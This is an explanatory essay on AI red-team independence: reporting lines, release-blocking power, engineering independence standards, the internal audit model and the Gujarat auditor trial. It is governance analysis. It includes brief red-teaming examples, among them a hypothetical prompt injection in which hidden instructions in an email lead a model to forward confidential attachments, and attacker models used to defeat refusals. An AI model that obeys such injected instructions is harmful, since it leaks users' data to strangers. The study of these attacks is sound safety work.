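# Independence of Red Teams from Product Delivery: Reporting Lines and the Power to Block Releases

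## What does a red team do, and how is a release decided?

A red team attacks a system, or the assumptions behind it, to find failures before others do. The practice began in armies and spread to computer security, and companies that build artificial intelligence now run red teams against their own models. A tester might try to get a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent, or check whether a malicious web page can make the model email out a customer's files. The results help the company decide whether to release each model, when, and with what restrictions.

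In-house red teamers are paid by the company that wants to sell the model, and some report to the managers who promised the launch date. Does that matter, and should testers help decide whether the model is released, or only give advice?

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colour to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe* (Ray, 2024) dates the term itself to Cold War exercises in which American red teams played the Soviets. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency began sending red teams against classified computer systems. Another kind of red teaming, which challenges plans rather than breaking into systems, grew after the attacks of September 2001. The Pentagon built it up and trained officers at Fort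 Leavenworth to find flaws in plans that everyone around them had accepted.

In security, a red team's job is limited to simulating attacks. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *red team* as a group with permission to imitate an adversary's attack, to show what a successful attack would do and what works for the defenders, known as the blue team. For AI, there is no settled definition. The standards bodies ISO and IEC began work in April 2025 on a specification, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, whose planned scope includes one. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) finds no coherent theory behind the practice, only a shared aim of covering every way in which a system could do harm.

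### Attacking a model

NIST's report *AI 700-2* (2025) includes the instructions NIST gave red teamers in a pilot, which illustrate the work with a harmless example. One task was to make a chatbot reveal the plot twists of a television series, which stood in for private or dangerous information. Testers could also succeed by getting the chatbot to withhold something it was allowed to reveal, because a guardrail that blocks everything has also failed.

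Commercial red teams do the same with more at stake. Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018, and Susanna Ray describes its members playing roles from a teenage prankster to a known adversary seeking data. They can attack the model alone or the whole application built around it, such as a search engine, and the two can fail in different ways. They also have to repeat their attacks. In a 2023 account of the team's practice, Microsoft pointed out that conventional software generally gives the same output for the same input, whereas a generative model may refuse a prompt on one attempt and comply on the next. Machines now do part of this repetitive work. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI ran attacker models to try to talk the new model out of its refusals.

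When an attack works, the tester writes it up as a finding, which documents the failure or weakness, its severity and the conditions under which it occurs. For example, the tester might report that with email access switched on, the model forwarded a confidential attachment in three of twenty attempts after reading a message with hidden instructions. This becomes a finding once someone adds a severity rating. "The model is gullible" is not a finding because it gives neither the severity nor the conditions.

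### Neighbouring kinds of testing

Red teaming differs from capability evaluation, though people often group the two together. Capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as how many of a fixed set of programming problems it solves or how far it gets with a laboratory protocol. Evaluators want a number that can be validly compared with others, while red teamers often want only an example of a failure. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes much red teaming as a kind of existence proof, in which one successful attack shows that a failure is possible but not how often it will happen.

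Testing with a fixed list of prompts and red teaming can produce different results for the same product. In example results from its pilot, NIST scored applications for risk on a scale with a maximum of 10. A travel-planning chatbot scored 0.72 on the fixed prompts and 2.88 under attack by red teamers, while a meal planner scored higher on the fixed prompts (6.30) than under attack (3.39). These figures are illustrative and come from a small trial, but they suggest that one test should not replace the other.

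In practice, red teaming and capability measurement overlap. In its April 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported "expert red teaming" that measured the model's capability by having specialists compare its scientific help with that of human experts of differing skill.

Quality assurance checks whether a product meets its specification, mostly for users who behave as expected. Some of what companies call red teaming is closer to quality assurance. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people working in or near red teaming in China, and one described testing a virtual make-up and clothing app on a weak network connection.

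An audit examines an organisation as well as its product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines it as a systematic process in which a qualified party reviews a company's activities, records, technologies and claims to establish whether stated information is accurate or whether the company meets the applicable standards. While a red teamer tries to make the model leak data, an auditor might ask whether anyone tried, whether they had the access the company claims, and whether the result reached the person who approved the launch.

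### From finished training to launch

The product chain is the set of managers and teams whose success depends on shipping the product, from the engineers up to the executive who owns the launch. A reporting line connects an employee to the people who assign the employee's work, decide their pay, promotion and dismissal, and receive their findings.

In a hypothetical example, a company finishes training a model called Heron on 2 March. Its sales team has told its biggest customers to expect Heron on 20 April.

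**Candidate.** Developers save versions of a model during training, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 calls snapshots. Heron's researchers choose one as the candidate for release. They would like to keep improving it, while the product engineers would like it to stop changing so that they can build on it. Staff also want to use the new model for their own work straight away, and some companies put their first release gate before this internal use. A release gate is a point that a product may not pass until it meets stated conditions or a named person approves. Anthropic held a 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview's alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) before opening an early version to widespread internal use. OpenAI describes a "blocking" alignment evaluation at the same point for GPT-6 Astra.

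**Testing window.** The executive who owns Heron's launch sets the date. The red team can test from when it receives the release candidate until that date, minus the time needed for fixes. The testers ask for six weeks and a version without safety filters, but get three weeks. A short window limits slow tests most. Anthropic ran its biological red teaming on an earlier snapshot of Claude Mythos Preview because that work takes longer, and used automated tests to argue that the two versions had comparable dangerous capabilities. This is a reasonable workaround, but it means testers ran the most thorough tests on a slightly different model.

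**Findings.** In the second week, a tester discovers the email attack described above and wants a full record of it. The engineers who built Heron's email feature would prefer it to be a fluke, and they ask her to reproduce it. The request is fair, but it takes two days.

**Severity rating.** The company's rule forbids releasing Heron with any open "critical" finding, so the release depends on how the attack is rated. The red team rates it critical. The product manager argues for "moderate" because few customers will connect their email in the first month. Some companies have a separate group judge severity. At Microsoft, according to Susanna Ray, the red team passes an issue to a measurement team, which judges how serious the threat is, and other groups then deal with it.

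Heron's engineers can fix a flaw by retraining the model, putting a filter in front of it, rewriting its standing instructions or switching the feature off. They want the easiest repair that will close the ticket. A flaw in a filter takes them a day to fix, but a flaw in the basic design can stop the launch. Ren and colleagues found the most resistance to findings that would be disruptive to fix. One interviewee, who worked for a firm that sells red teaming, recalled a boss hinting on the fifth day of testing that the defenders ought to win, to save trouble later. The tester of the make-up app said her company had a running joke that the product director and the red team are always on opposing sides.

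**Retest.** The red team repeats the original attack on the repaired model, then tries variants of it. It also reruns old attacks, since fixing one weakness can bring back another. OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra, using jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) from earlier rounds of testing. Majumdar and colleagues treat this loop of tracking, ranking, fixing and verifying as what separates red teaming from an exercise done for show. Retesting comes at the end of the schedule, when everyone has the least time for it. In Heron's retest, the original attack no longer works, but a reworded version succeeds once in fifty attempts.

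**Recommendation.** The head of the red team writes to the decision-maker and advises launching without the email feature. Colleagues in the product reporting line see a draft and suggest softer wording. At Anthropic, subject experts document their findings, the company gathers internal feedback, and one official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, determines how the new model changes the company's published risk assessment.

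**Decision.** Somebody now has to decide whether to launch Heron in full, launch it with limits, delay it or drop it. If the email feature goes out with its weakness, good practice calls for a risk acceptance, which is a recorded decision by a named owner to proceed with a known, unresolved risk. Companies have chosen options short of a full launch. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short on safety, as Alyssa Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small number of partners but withheld it from the public, and stated that its scaling policy had not required it to withhold the model. A company can therefore assess a model's risk separately from deciding whether to launch it.

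**Launch.** Heron launches on 20 April without email. The product chain can count new customers by that evening, but the red team has no comparable figure to report because the leak it prevented never happened.

The motives in this account are plausible, but the direct evidence for them is limited. The people Ren and colleagues interviewed were 26 years old on average, more than half had less than a year of red-teaming experience, and many worked in universities. Their accounts come from a part of the industry somewhat removed from the laboratories that build the most capable models.

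### The objection that testing comes too late

In Heron's story, the red team starts work only once the model exists. Majumdar and colleagues regard this as the central mistake of AI red teaming. They say red teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking, in which a designated team challenged a project's assumptions while others were still deciding whether to go ahead, and that AI companies have narrowed it to searching for flaws in finished models. They would keep the attacks on models as the "micro" level and add a "macro" level that covers seven stages from inception to retirement. At inception, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all, whom the system might harm, and what it must never do.

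Their history is a little too simple. They accept that cybersecurity had made red teaming strictly adversarial before AI companies adopted it, and security red teams were already attacking working systems in the 1980s. Their argument is also about the purpose of red teaming, and they don't compare outcomes between early and late red teams. But their description of current practice agrees with what others have found. Ren and colleagues counted eleven accounts in which red teaming started after the software was built and four in which it came just before release.

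The later a red team joins a project, the more it needs the authority to block a release. A team that joins during planning can get a dangerous feature dropped while that is still easy to do. A team that joins three weeks before launch can only advise against the release unless it has the authority to stop it. Joining early also has a drawback, because testers then work alongside the developers for months. One interviewee thought that red teamers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for bugs along the same lines and become less creative.

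### Who employs, who hears, who decides

Arguments about independent red teams tend to run together three matters that a company can settle separately.

A red team's independence depends partly on who employs and rewards the testers. If the launch executive sets their bonuses, they have a reason to find fewer problems or to describe them more mildly. Hiring an outside firm doesn't remove this pressure, because the firm still has a client to please. The interviewee whose boss hinted that the defenders should win was working for a contractor.

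Independence also depends on who receives the findings. A tester with complete job security may still send every report to the product manager, who can withhold it. Conversely, a junior engineer inside the product team may be able to send findings directly to the board.

Most of what a red team produces is advice. Blocking power, the formal authority to delay or refuse a release, is separate, and a company can give it to the red team, a safety officer, a committee, or nobody below the chief executive.

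The claim to be tested is that testers outside the product chain can withhold a release without political pressure, meaning ordinary office pressure such as hints from superiors, threatened budgets and stalled careers. This is a strong claim, given the three matters above. A team outside the chain may have no power beyond writing a memo. A team with formal blocking power may never use it because the launch executive controls its members' promotions. A team with both distance and power may still face pressure from higher in the company, because a late model costs the whole company money.

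Separating a red team from product delivery can also reduce its access. *Frontier AI Auditing* observes that a company's own statements about its models can draw on inside access but lack credibility, while assessors with no conflict of interest often lack the access they would need to judge the risk. Heron's tester found the email flaw because she had ready access to the model, the feature and the engineers. Moving her out of the product chain would protect her from pressure to meet the launch date, but she would keep that access only if the company took care to preserve it.

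## What makes a red team independent?

A red team is independent to the extent that the people whose work it attacks do not control what it tests, what it reports or what happens to its members' careers. Inside a single company this is a matter of degree, so outsiders learn very little from hearing that a red team is independent until the company explains who controls each of these things.

Software engineers separated these kinds of control long before anyone red-teamed a chatbot. Buyers of software that flies spacecraft or guides weapons often pay for independent verification and validation, in which a group other than the developers checks that the software matches its specification and does what its users need. Like a red team, these checkers are in the awkward position of looking for faults in something that others want to finish, but their work isn't red teaming because they don't act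 as adversaries.

The 2004 edition of IEEE 1012, a standard from the professional association for electrical and electronics engineers, divides checkers' independence into three kinds: technical, managerial and financial (IEEE, 2005). IEEE has since published a newer edition (IEEE, 2025).

### Technical, managerial and financial independence

Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in building the software and form their own understanding of the problem and the solution, so they are less likely to share the builders' blind spots. Suppose the engineers who built the email feature of Heron, the hypothetical model, tested it with a script that never hides instructions in an attachment. If the red team borrows that script, it will miss the same attack the engineers missed. IEEE therefore wants checkers to use their own tools. Where a second version of a tool would cost too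 much, they may share the engineers' version but should test it before relying on it.

A newer version of this problem can arise in AI testing when developers and red teamers use the same model to label harmful answers and don't check its labels against human ones. Both groups would then miss the same failures when the model made a mistake. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes automated tests in which one model plays a hostile user and another labels the answers that contain harmful content. Microsoft compares those labels with human ones.

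Checkers have managerial independence when they belong to an organisation separate from the developers and the programme's managers, and choose what to examine, how, and which problems to pursue. They send their findings to the developers and the programme's managers at the same time, without needing the developers' approval first. Heron's red team lacked this protection when colleagues in the product reporting line saw its draft recommendation and suggested softer wording. With simultaneous delivery, those colleagues could still have disputed the wording, but the decision-maker would already have had the original.

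This kind of independence does not include control over the launch date. A committee that reviewed NASA's space shuttle software used the same three kinds in *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software* (National Academies Press), but it had the checkers plan their activities "within the framework of the system schedules". Under that definition, Heron's testers may decide how to spend their three weeks but are not entitled to six. To get more time, they need the power to block the release, an ally who has it, or a company rule that sets a minimum testing period.

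Financial independence means that someone outside the development organisation controls the checkers' budget. Otherwise, managers of a late project can use the testing money to cover its overrun, and the checkers have to stop before they finish. A red team's budget includes computing time as well as salaries, and product engineers may want the same machines in the weeks before a launch.

A team can be independent in one way but not another. At the time of the shuttle review, the safety and quality office at NASA's Johnson Space Center reported to the centre's director rather than the shuttle programme, so the committee judged it managerially independent. But the shuttle programme paid for part of the office's checking, which an organisation chart would not have shown, and the committee concluded that the office was not financially independent.

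### Dismissal, access and freedom to report

IEEE's definition leaves gaps when applied to a red team, because a company can protect the team's budget and still replace its head with somebody more agreeable. Independence also depends on who appoints and can dismiss the head, and on whether either decision needs the consent of someone with no stake in the launch.

Independence also depends on access to the system, because whoever controls access can control the result without changing anyone's pay or editing the report. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) writes standards for electrical and electronic equipment, including IEC 61508, which covers electronic systems that perform safety functions. A text of that standard (IEC, 1997) gave safety assessors access to everyone involved in a system's development and to all relevant information and equipment. If Heron's product manager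 refuses to give the red team a version without safety filters, every attack has to get past the filters before it reaches the model. The team then cannot learn what the model would do for a customer who had found a way round them.

Freedom to report requires more than IEEE's rule against approval by the developers, because a senior executive outside the development team can still ask that a report go no further than her. A red team needs a way to report to somebody above the launch executive, and its members need protection from punishment when they use it. It is harder to decide how freely they should report outside the company, because a finding may contain working instructions for an attack.

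### Degrees of independence

IEEE graded five common arrangements on its three kinds of independence:

| Form | Arrangement | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation does the checking | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | Separate checkers report to the main contractor, which also does some or all of the development | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
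| Integrated | Checkers have separate management and money but work side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Internal | The developer uses its own staff, preferably people who did not build the software | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's staff check that colleagues follow procedure, and attend the same reviews | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

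IEEE counts the modified form as financially independent because the checkers have a separate budget. The National Academies Press committee was more sceptical, observing that these checkers take both direction and funding from the same organisation as the developers. The committee has the better case, because a separate budget protects this year's tests, but the checkers know that the same organisation will set next year's budget.

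IEC 61508 ties the degree of independence to the harm a failure could do. The three degrees are an independent person, an independent department and an independent organisation. In the 1997 text, an independent person is enough where a failure could cause a minor injury. Where it could kill one person, the minimum is an independent person or department, depending on the design. Where it could kill several people, the minimum is a department or an organisation, and where it could kill very many, IEC recommends an independent organisation as the minimum. A company that uses a lower degree should record its reasons. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*, a supplier's guide, shows the same scale in the 2010 edition, set against the four safety integrity levels, which grade how dependable a protective function has to be.

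Where IEC allows either of two degrees of independence, it lists the circumstances that favour the stricter one: little experience with similar designs, greater complexity, a novel design, novel technology and a lack of standard features. All of these apply to a new frontier AI model. If the red team is testing whether the model could help someone make a nerve agent, the possible harm also belongs in the top category.

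Functional safety is only an analogy for red teaming, which deals mainly with malicious attacks. The third edition of IEC's functional safety standard, on which voting closed on 13 November 2026, leaves requirements about such attacks mostly to other standards, but it refines the treatment of independence (IEC, 2026). The draft, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, 2025), has separate tables of minimum independence for verification, for validation, and for audit and assessment. An AI company could likewise accept less independence for routine checks than for the final attack on a release candidate.

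An independent organisation can be part of the same company as the main developers. IEC accepts this if the organisation's management and other resources are separate from the developers'. The US Navy had a similar arrangement for its Trident submarines, in which one laboratory wrote the software and another checked it. The shuttle committee classed this as the classical form, although both laboratories belonged to the Navy.

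Carmakers use a finer scale for the independence of people who review safety work. It comes from the safety management part of the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 (ISO, 2018), and 42how's *EPB System Functional Safety Note (19)* explains its four levels. Greater hazards require higher levels. At I0 a review is advisable, and if there is one, someone other than the author must do it. At I1 the review is mandatory. At I2 the reviewer must come from a different team and have a different direct superior. At I3 the reviewer must be independent of the responsible department in management, resources and the authority to release the work.

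I3 is the most relevant to red teams because it covers release authority. It rules out a reviewer who works for the department that signs off the product, but it doesn't give reviewers a veto. If the heads of Heron's red team and product team both answer to a vice-president who approves the launch, a tester could meet I2 and fail I3.

### The internal audit model

Internal auditors have long faced the same problem as red teams, because a company employs them to find fault with its own managers. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) sets the profession's rules in its Global Internal Audit Standards, the current version of which took effect in January 2025. The IIA's *Chief Audit Executive's Guide to Domain III* (2024) explains that the board gives the audit function its mandate (its authority, role and responsibilities) and that the function answers directly to the board or one of its committees.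 A charter records the mandate and, according to The IIA's *Two-way Mapping* (2024), the function's position in the organisation and its reporting relationships, so a new executive cannot quietly change them.

The chief auditor usually has two reporting lines. The functional line runs to the board and, according to OpenExamPrep's study guide for auditors, *Core Workflows and Decision Points*, includes approval of the charter, the audit plan and the budget, and evaluation of the chief auditor. Under the Standards, the board also authorises the chief auditor's appointment and removal. The administrative line runs to a senior manager and covers day-to-day matters such as leave, expenses and office support. The IIA, in guidance written for an earlier version of the Standards, recommended that this manager be the chief executive. A financial controller or middle manager would be a poor choice,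 because the auditors may have to examine that person's work.

A red team could copy this arrangement. A board committee would approve its plan and budget and would have to agree before anyone dismissed its head. The chief technology officer would sign her expenses. Directors do not meet often enough to settle a dispute over the severity of Heron's email flaw in the second week of testing, but the committee could make sure that the person arguing for "critical" does not lose her job over it.

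The Chartered IIA, the British institute, warns that people can easily overstep the boundary between two reporting lines, and that auditors can lose their independence while still appearing independent on paper. The same could happen to a red team. The administrative manager sees the team's head every week and decides how fast she can fill a vacancy and whether her staff get desks near the engineers, and the board committee may never hear about these decisions.

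In The IIA's model, auditors also stay out of management's responsibilities, because taking them on would compromise their objectivity. A chief auditor can tell the board that a launch was reckless, but does not decide whether to launch. A red team with blocking power shares in that decision, and afterwards it has a stake in the launch having been safe. A red team's reporting line can therefore follow the audit model, but the model is a poor guide to its veto.

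### Four hard cases

Microsoft describes its AI Red Team as a centralised group that "operates independently of product teams" and tests the company's highest-risk AI systems before deployment. It carried out 67 operations in 2024. Product teams also attack their own systems, with tools and guidance from expert red teamers. The central team's technical independence looks strong, since its members do not build what they test, as Ray also reported. The team's founder, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, recalls in SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team* that it had access to GPT-4 before ChatGPT's public release in 2022 and found that its existing tools no longer worked.

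The red team's separation from product teams does not determine who controls its budget or who could dismiss its head. Microsoft counts the team as part of a wider responsible AI community, overseen by a council led by Brad Smith, the company's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer and executive vice president of AI. Scott's job therefore combines oversight of AI risk with responsibility for AI, though the two have to be combined somewhere in any company. The team is independent of the people who build each product, but not of Microsoft's interest in selling AI. In the shuttle committee's terms, it is an internal team, which keeps some independence but remains subject to what the committee called "the pressures of corporate profit and expediency".

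A contractor may be less independent than an in-house red team, even though it looks more so. Suppose Heron's product manager hires an outside firm, limits its test to the chat window and pays its invoice. The firm's testers have technical independence because they did not build the product, but they have little independence from the manager who sets their scope and pays them. The email feature is outside that scope, so they cannot find its flaw.

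A red team's independence depends less on who pays for its work than on who can cancel it. Virginia Tech's *Independent Verification & Validation (IV&V)* requires an outside reviewer for the university's very high-risk, complex technology projects. The development organisation bears the whole cost but cannot skip the review. The arrangement would be even stronger if someone else chose the reviewer and wrote the scope.

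In another case, a safety team sits outside the product division, but under a head of research whose bonus depends on launches. He belongs to the product chain because the company judges him on shipping. The team may have built none of the products it tests, but its managerial and financial independence are weak. Moving it elsewhere in the research division would not help. The company would have to change what it rewards the head of research for, or give someone else control of the team's pay, budget and findings.

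A tester on loan is the hardest to classify. Suppose an engineer from Heron's product team joins the red team for six months and will then return. She takes her tasks from the head of the red team and sends her findings wherever the red team sends them, so she looks independent day to day. But her next promotion depends on the people whose launch she might delay. She also knows where the weak code is because she wrote some of it, and she has no technical independence when testing that code. The company could have her attack products other than Heron, let the head of the red team write her appraisal, and promise her a post elsewhere if she would rather not return. Without terms like these, her independence is weak from the first day because everyone knows when she will return to Heron's team.

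### The cost of distance

The main objection to separating testers from developers is that a distant team learns less and influences the product too late. The US Air Force told the shuttle committee that independent checkers found errors others would have missed, and that their presence alone made developers more careful. But it had also found that the further the checkers were from the developers' daily work, the longer their findings took to reach the people who could use them. This is one organisation's account of its own experience, not a measurement, but it is easy to see how distance causes delay. A tester who misses the design meetings doesn't know which documents to ask for, and may spend the first week of a three-week test learning what an engineer could have explained in an afternoon.

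In its 2003 report on the Defense Department's red teaming, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, described several ways red teams can fail. The bureaucracy can capture a team, which then loses its independence. A team can also be so far from the decision that everyone treats it as just another outside critic. Micah Zenko argues in *Red Team* (2015) that red teamers need enough distance from an organisation to be objective while being close enough to understand how it works.

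A company can meet much of this objection by sharing information with the red team while keeping its pay, mandate and reporting separate from product delivery. In IEEE's integrated form, checkers review unfinished work alongside the developers, but a separate organisation manages and funds them. On Heron, a red teamer would attend design meetings from the start and have the same access to code and test systems as the engineers. The head of the red team would assign her work and appraise her, and her findings would go to the engineers and the launch executive's superior at the same time.

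This arrangement also has drawbacks. The shuttle committee warned that embedded checkers can unconsciously approve a group's faulty decisions, and a separate salary does not prevent this. IEEE says that in the integrated form, the successes of the checkers and the developers "are closely coupled", so they cooperate. This is risky for a red team because a tester who succeeds only when the product succeeds has a reason to want it shipped. To reduce that risk, her appraisal could reward her for sharing information promptly with the engineers, regardless of whether the product launches.

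A company with enough staff can also use two groups of testers. The first works with the product team from the planning stage. The second doesn't see the model until near the end, has no friends on the product team, and doesn't know why the design once seemed sensible. The first group might have caught Heron's email flaw in January, when the feature existed only in a design document. The second would have been more likely to think of the reworded attack that got through in April.

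## How do reporting lines affect what testers report and whether they are believed?

A manager who wants a model to pass its red-team test can influence the result without asking anyone to lie. If the launch executive decides what the testers attack, how long they have and who reads the results, the decision-maker can be misled even when every tester is honest.

### Pressure without lying

Suppose the executive launching Heron, the hypothetical model, asks the red team to focus on the features that most customers will use in the first month. That would leave out the email feature and its flaw, even though the request sounds sensible.

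The executive may also control the testers' access. For example, giving them ordinary customer accounts with a daily message limit caps the number of attacks they can try.

A shorter test finds less. In Heron's retest, a reworded attack succeeded once in fifty attempts. At that rate, a tester has a 95% chance of seeing the attack work at least once in 150 attempts, a 64% chance in 50, and a 40% chance in 25. A tester who runs out of time after 25 attempts may therefore truthfully report that the attack never worked.

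A finding's severity rating depends partly on whether it is logged as one issue or several. Heron might obey instructions hidden in a message, open attachments without asking, and send email to strangers. Together these behaviors make up the attachment leak that the red team rated critical, but a product manager could log them as three separate issues and rate each one moderate. Heron's rule stops a release only for critical findings, so the leak would then no longer block it.

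The company also has to decide how often an attack may succeed before the model fails the test. With a threshold of 5%, Heron would pass despite the reworded attack, which works 2% of the time. An attacker who sent 10,000 malicious emails would get about 200 confidential files. Some companies might accept that risk, but the threshold is much harder to defend if the product team proposed it after seeing the 2% result.

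Reporting lines can also affect how findings are worded and circulated. "The model forwards confidential attachments to strangers" might become "in rare adversarial conditions, the model may mishandle attachments". Both sentences are true, but only the first is likely to delay a launch. Even a well-worded finding has no effect if it sits in a queue of several hundred tickets until the day after the release.

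Small losses at each of these seven points add up. Suppose a good, unconstrained red team would warn the decision-maker about 80% of dangerous models. If the choices about scope, access, time, severity, threshold, wording and circulation each remove 13% of the remaining warnings, the decision-maker hears about only 30% of dangerous models. This can happen without anyone covering anything up, and most of the choices have a respectable reason.

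A company can make this harder by writing down the scope, access and pass threshold before testing starts, and recording who changes them. But a written plan has little effect on how hard testers look for problems. A tester who knows that her manager wants a pass may stop when the obvious attacks fail, and her report will look the same as one from a tester who kept going.

### What a pass is worth

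To judge a red team's report, a reader needs to know how often the team would raise an alarm about a dangerous model and how often it would raise one about a safe model. The reader can then use Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, to work out from those two rates how much to believe the report.

Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous. An independent tester flags 80% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. A dependent tester, who answers to the launch executive, flags 30% of dangerous models and 1% of safe ones. These rates are invented, but they make the effect easy to follow. If each tester examines 1,000 models, the results are:

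| | Independent tester | Dependent tester |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models flagged | 80 | 30 |
| Safe models flagged | 45 | 9 |
| Dangerous models passed | 20 | 70 |
| Safe models passed | 855 | 891 |
| Chance of danger after a pass | 2.3% | 7.3% |
| Chance of danger after a flag | 64% | 77% |

Before testing, a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. The independent tester passes 875 models, of which 20 are dangerous, so a model she has passed has a 2.3% chance of being dangerous, a reduction of more than three-quarters. The dependent tester passes 961 models, of which 70 are dangerous, so the chance is 7.3%, a reduction of about a quarter.

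The order reverses for warnings, which are more often correct when they come from the dependent tester. Of the 125 models that the independent tester flags, 80 (64%) are dangerous. The dependent tester flags only 39, but 30 of those (77%) are dangerous. A tester who speaks up despite good reasons to stay quiet probably has strong evidence. At least with these numbers, an executive would be wrong to dismiss a warning because it came from the product team's own testers.

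How strongly an alarm indicates danger depends on which alarms the pressure suppresses. In this example, pressure removes 80% of the false alarms but only 62.5% of the true ones, as might happen if nervous testers speak up only when they are certain. If it removed the same share of both, an alarm from either tester would mean a 64% chance of danger. Pressure might also suppress a larger share of true alarms than false ones, because real dangers can be the most disruptive to fix. If the dependent tester flagged 20% of dangerous models and 2% of safe ones, his alarm would mean only a 53% chance of danger. In all of these cases, his pass is weaker evidence of safety than the independent tester's.

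In this example, the independent tester stops 50 more dangerous models per thousand but also raises 36 more false alarms, each of which may delay a product that was ready. The extra delays are worth accepting if a dangerous release could help someone make a nerve agent, but not if the worst outcome is an embarrassing restaurant recommendation.

Outsiders also have to work out which kind of tester they are dealing with. A customer who thinks the two kinds are equally likely should estimate a 4.9% chance of danger after a pass. If the tester is independent, the right figure is 2.3%, but even a company with an honest red team can't expect customers to believe that figure until it can prove her independence.

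### The Gujarat trial

The strongest evidence that a tester's incentives change the results comes from a two-year randomised trial involving factories in Gujarat, in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the trial with the state's pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visited the plant in three seasons, measured its emissions, and sent a report to both the plant and the regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor. Strict rules barred any firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years running and let the regulator withdraw a dishonest auditor's certificate. But audits often sold for less than the measurements cost to take, which suggested that auditors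 weren't taking all of them.

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose about half at random for a new system and left the rest to hire auditors as before. They assigned an auditor at random to each plant in the new system and paid the auditor from a central fund. The fee was a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, while plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average.

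Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. The auditors knew their readings might be checked, but not where or when. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. Near the end of that year, the colleges made the same unannounced checks at a sample of plants under the old system.

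Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the colleges' checks found 59% over it. Auditors put 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, while the colleges found only 19% in that range. Auditors who made up a number apparently picked one that would pass without looking suspiciously good. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

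False reports of compliance fell by about 80% under the new system. Under the old system, auditors reported an average of about 85% of readings as compliant when about 56% were, so roughly a third or more of their passes were wrong. Under the new system, they reported about 67% as compliant when about 62% were, so roughly 8% or more of their passes were wrong.

The same audit firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when the researchers had assigned and paid it than when the plant had. This comparison was possible because some firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. It is the most useful result for red teams because it shows that the tester's situation affected the reports, and that the new system didn't simply attract better auditors. False reporting still continued under the new system. Auditors placed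 39% of particulate readings in the band just below the limit, where the colleges found 14%.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants, mostly because they put less pollution into water. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of that gap, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters, which risked the heaviest penalties if auditors reported honestly. When the regulator's own inspectors found readings more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases, compared with fewer than 10% when the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

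Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers, and without random assignment, auditors could still win business by being known as lenient. They have some evidence for the accuracy bonus, because reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped when the bonus began. But they introduced the bonus for all of these plants at once, so that comparison is weaker than the main result.

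The trial changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors, but not who received their reports, which went to the plant and the regulator under both systems. It therefore supports having testers chosen and paid by someone other than the people whose work they test. It is not evidence that sending the same tester's report to a different reader would make it more honest.

### Employees who report to the board

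Internal auditors are closer to an in-house red team than Gujarat's auditors are. *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk* (Norman, Rose and Rose, 2010) describes an experiment in which 172 experienced internal auditors assessed the risk of fraud. Some reported to management and others to the audit committee, the group of directors who oversee a company's accounts. The profession's rules favour reporting to the committee, but the auditors who did so rated the risk of fraud lower than those who reported to management.

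Norman and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to fear, since auditors saw more personal threat in reporting a high risk to the committee than to management. The researchers conclude that the committee can itself threaten auditors' independence.

A red teamer might feel the same way. Telling Heron's product manager that the email feature is dangerous is part of her job, and the two of them can argue about it informally. But if she reports it to a committee of directors, she is in effect accusing the product manager of building something dangerous, and the directors will want to know how sure she is. She may wait to report it until she is sure, or rate the danger as only "moderate".

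Because this was an experiment, the difference in ratings can be interpreted causally, which a survey would not allow. But it measured judgements in a study rather than at work, where an auditor might spend years with the same committee and learn to trust it. A lower rating is also not always less honest, since auditors might exaggerate a risk to get a manager's attention. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of the simplest reform, which is to send findings to the board and change nothing else.

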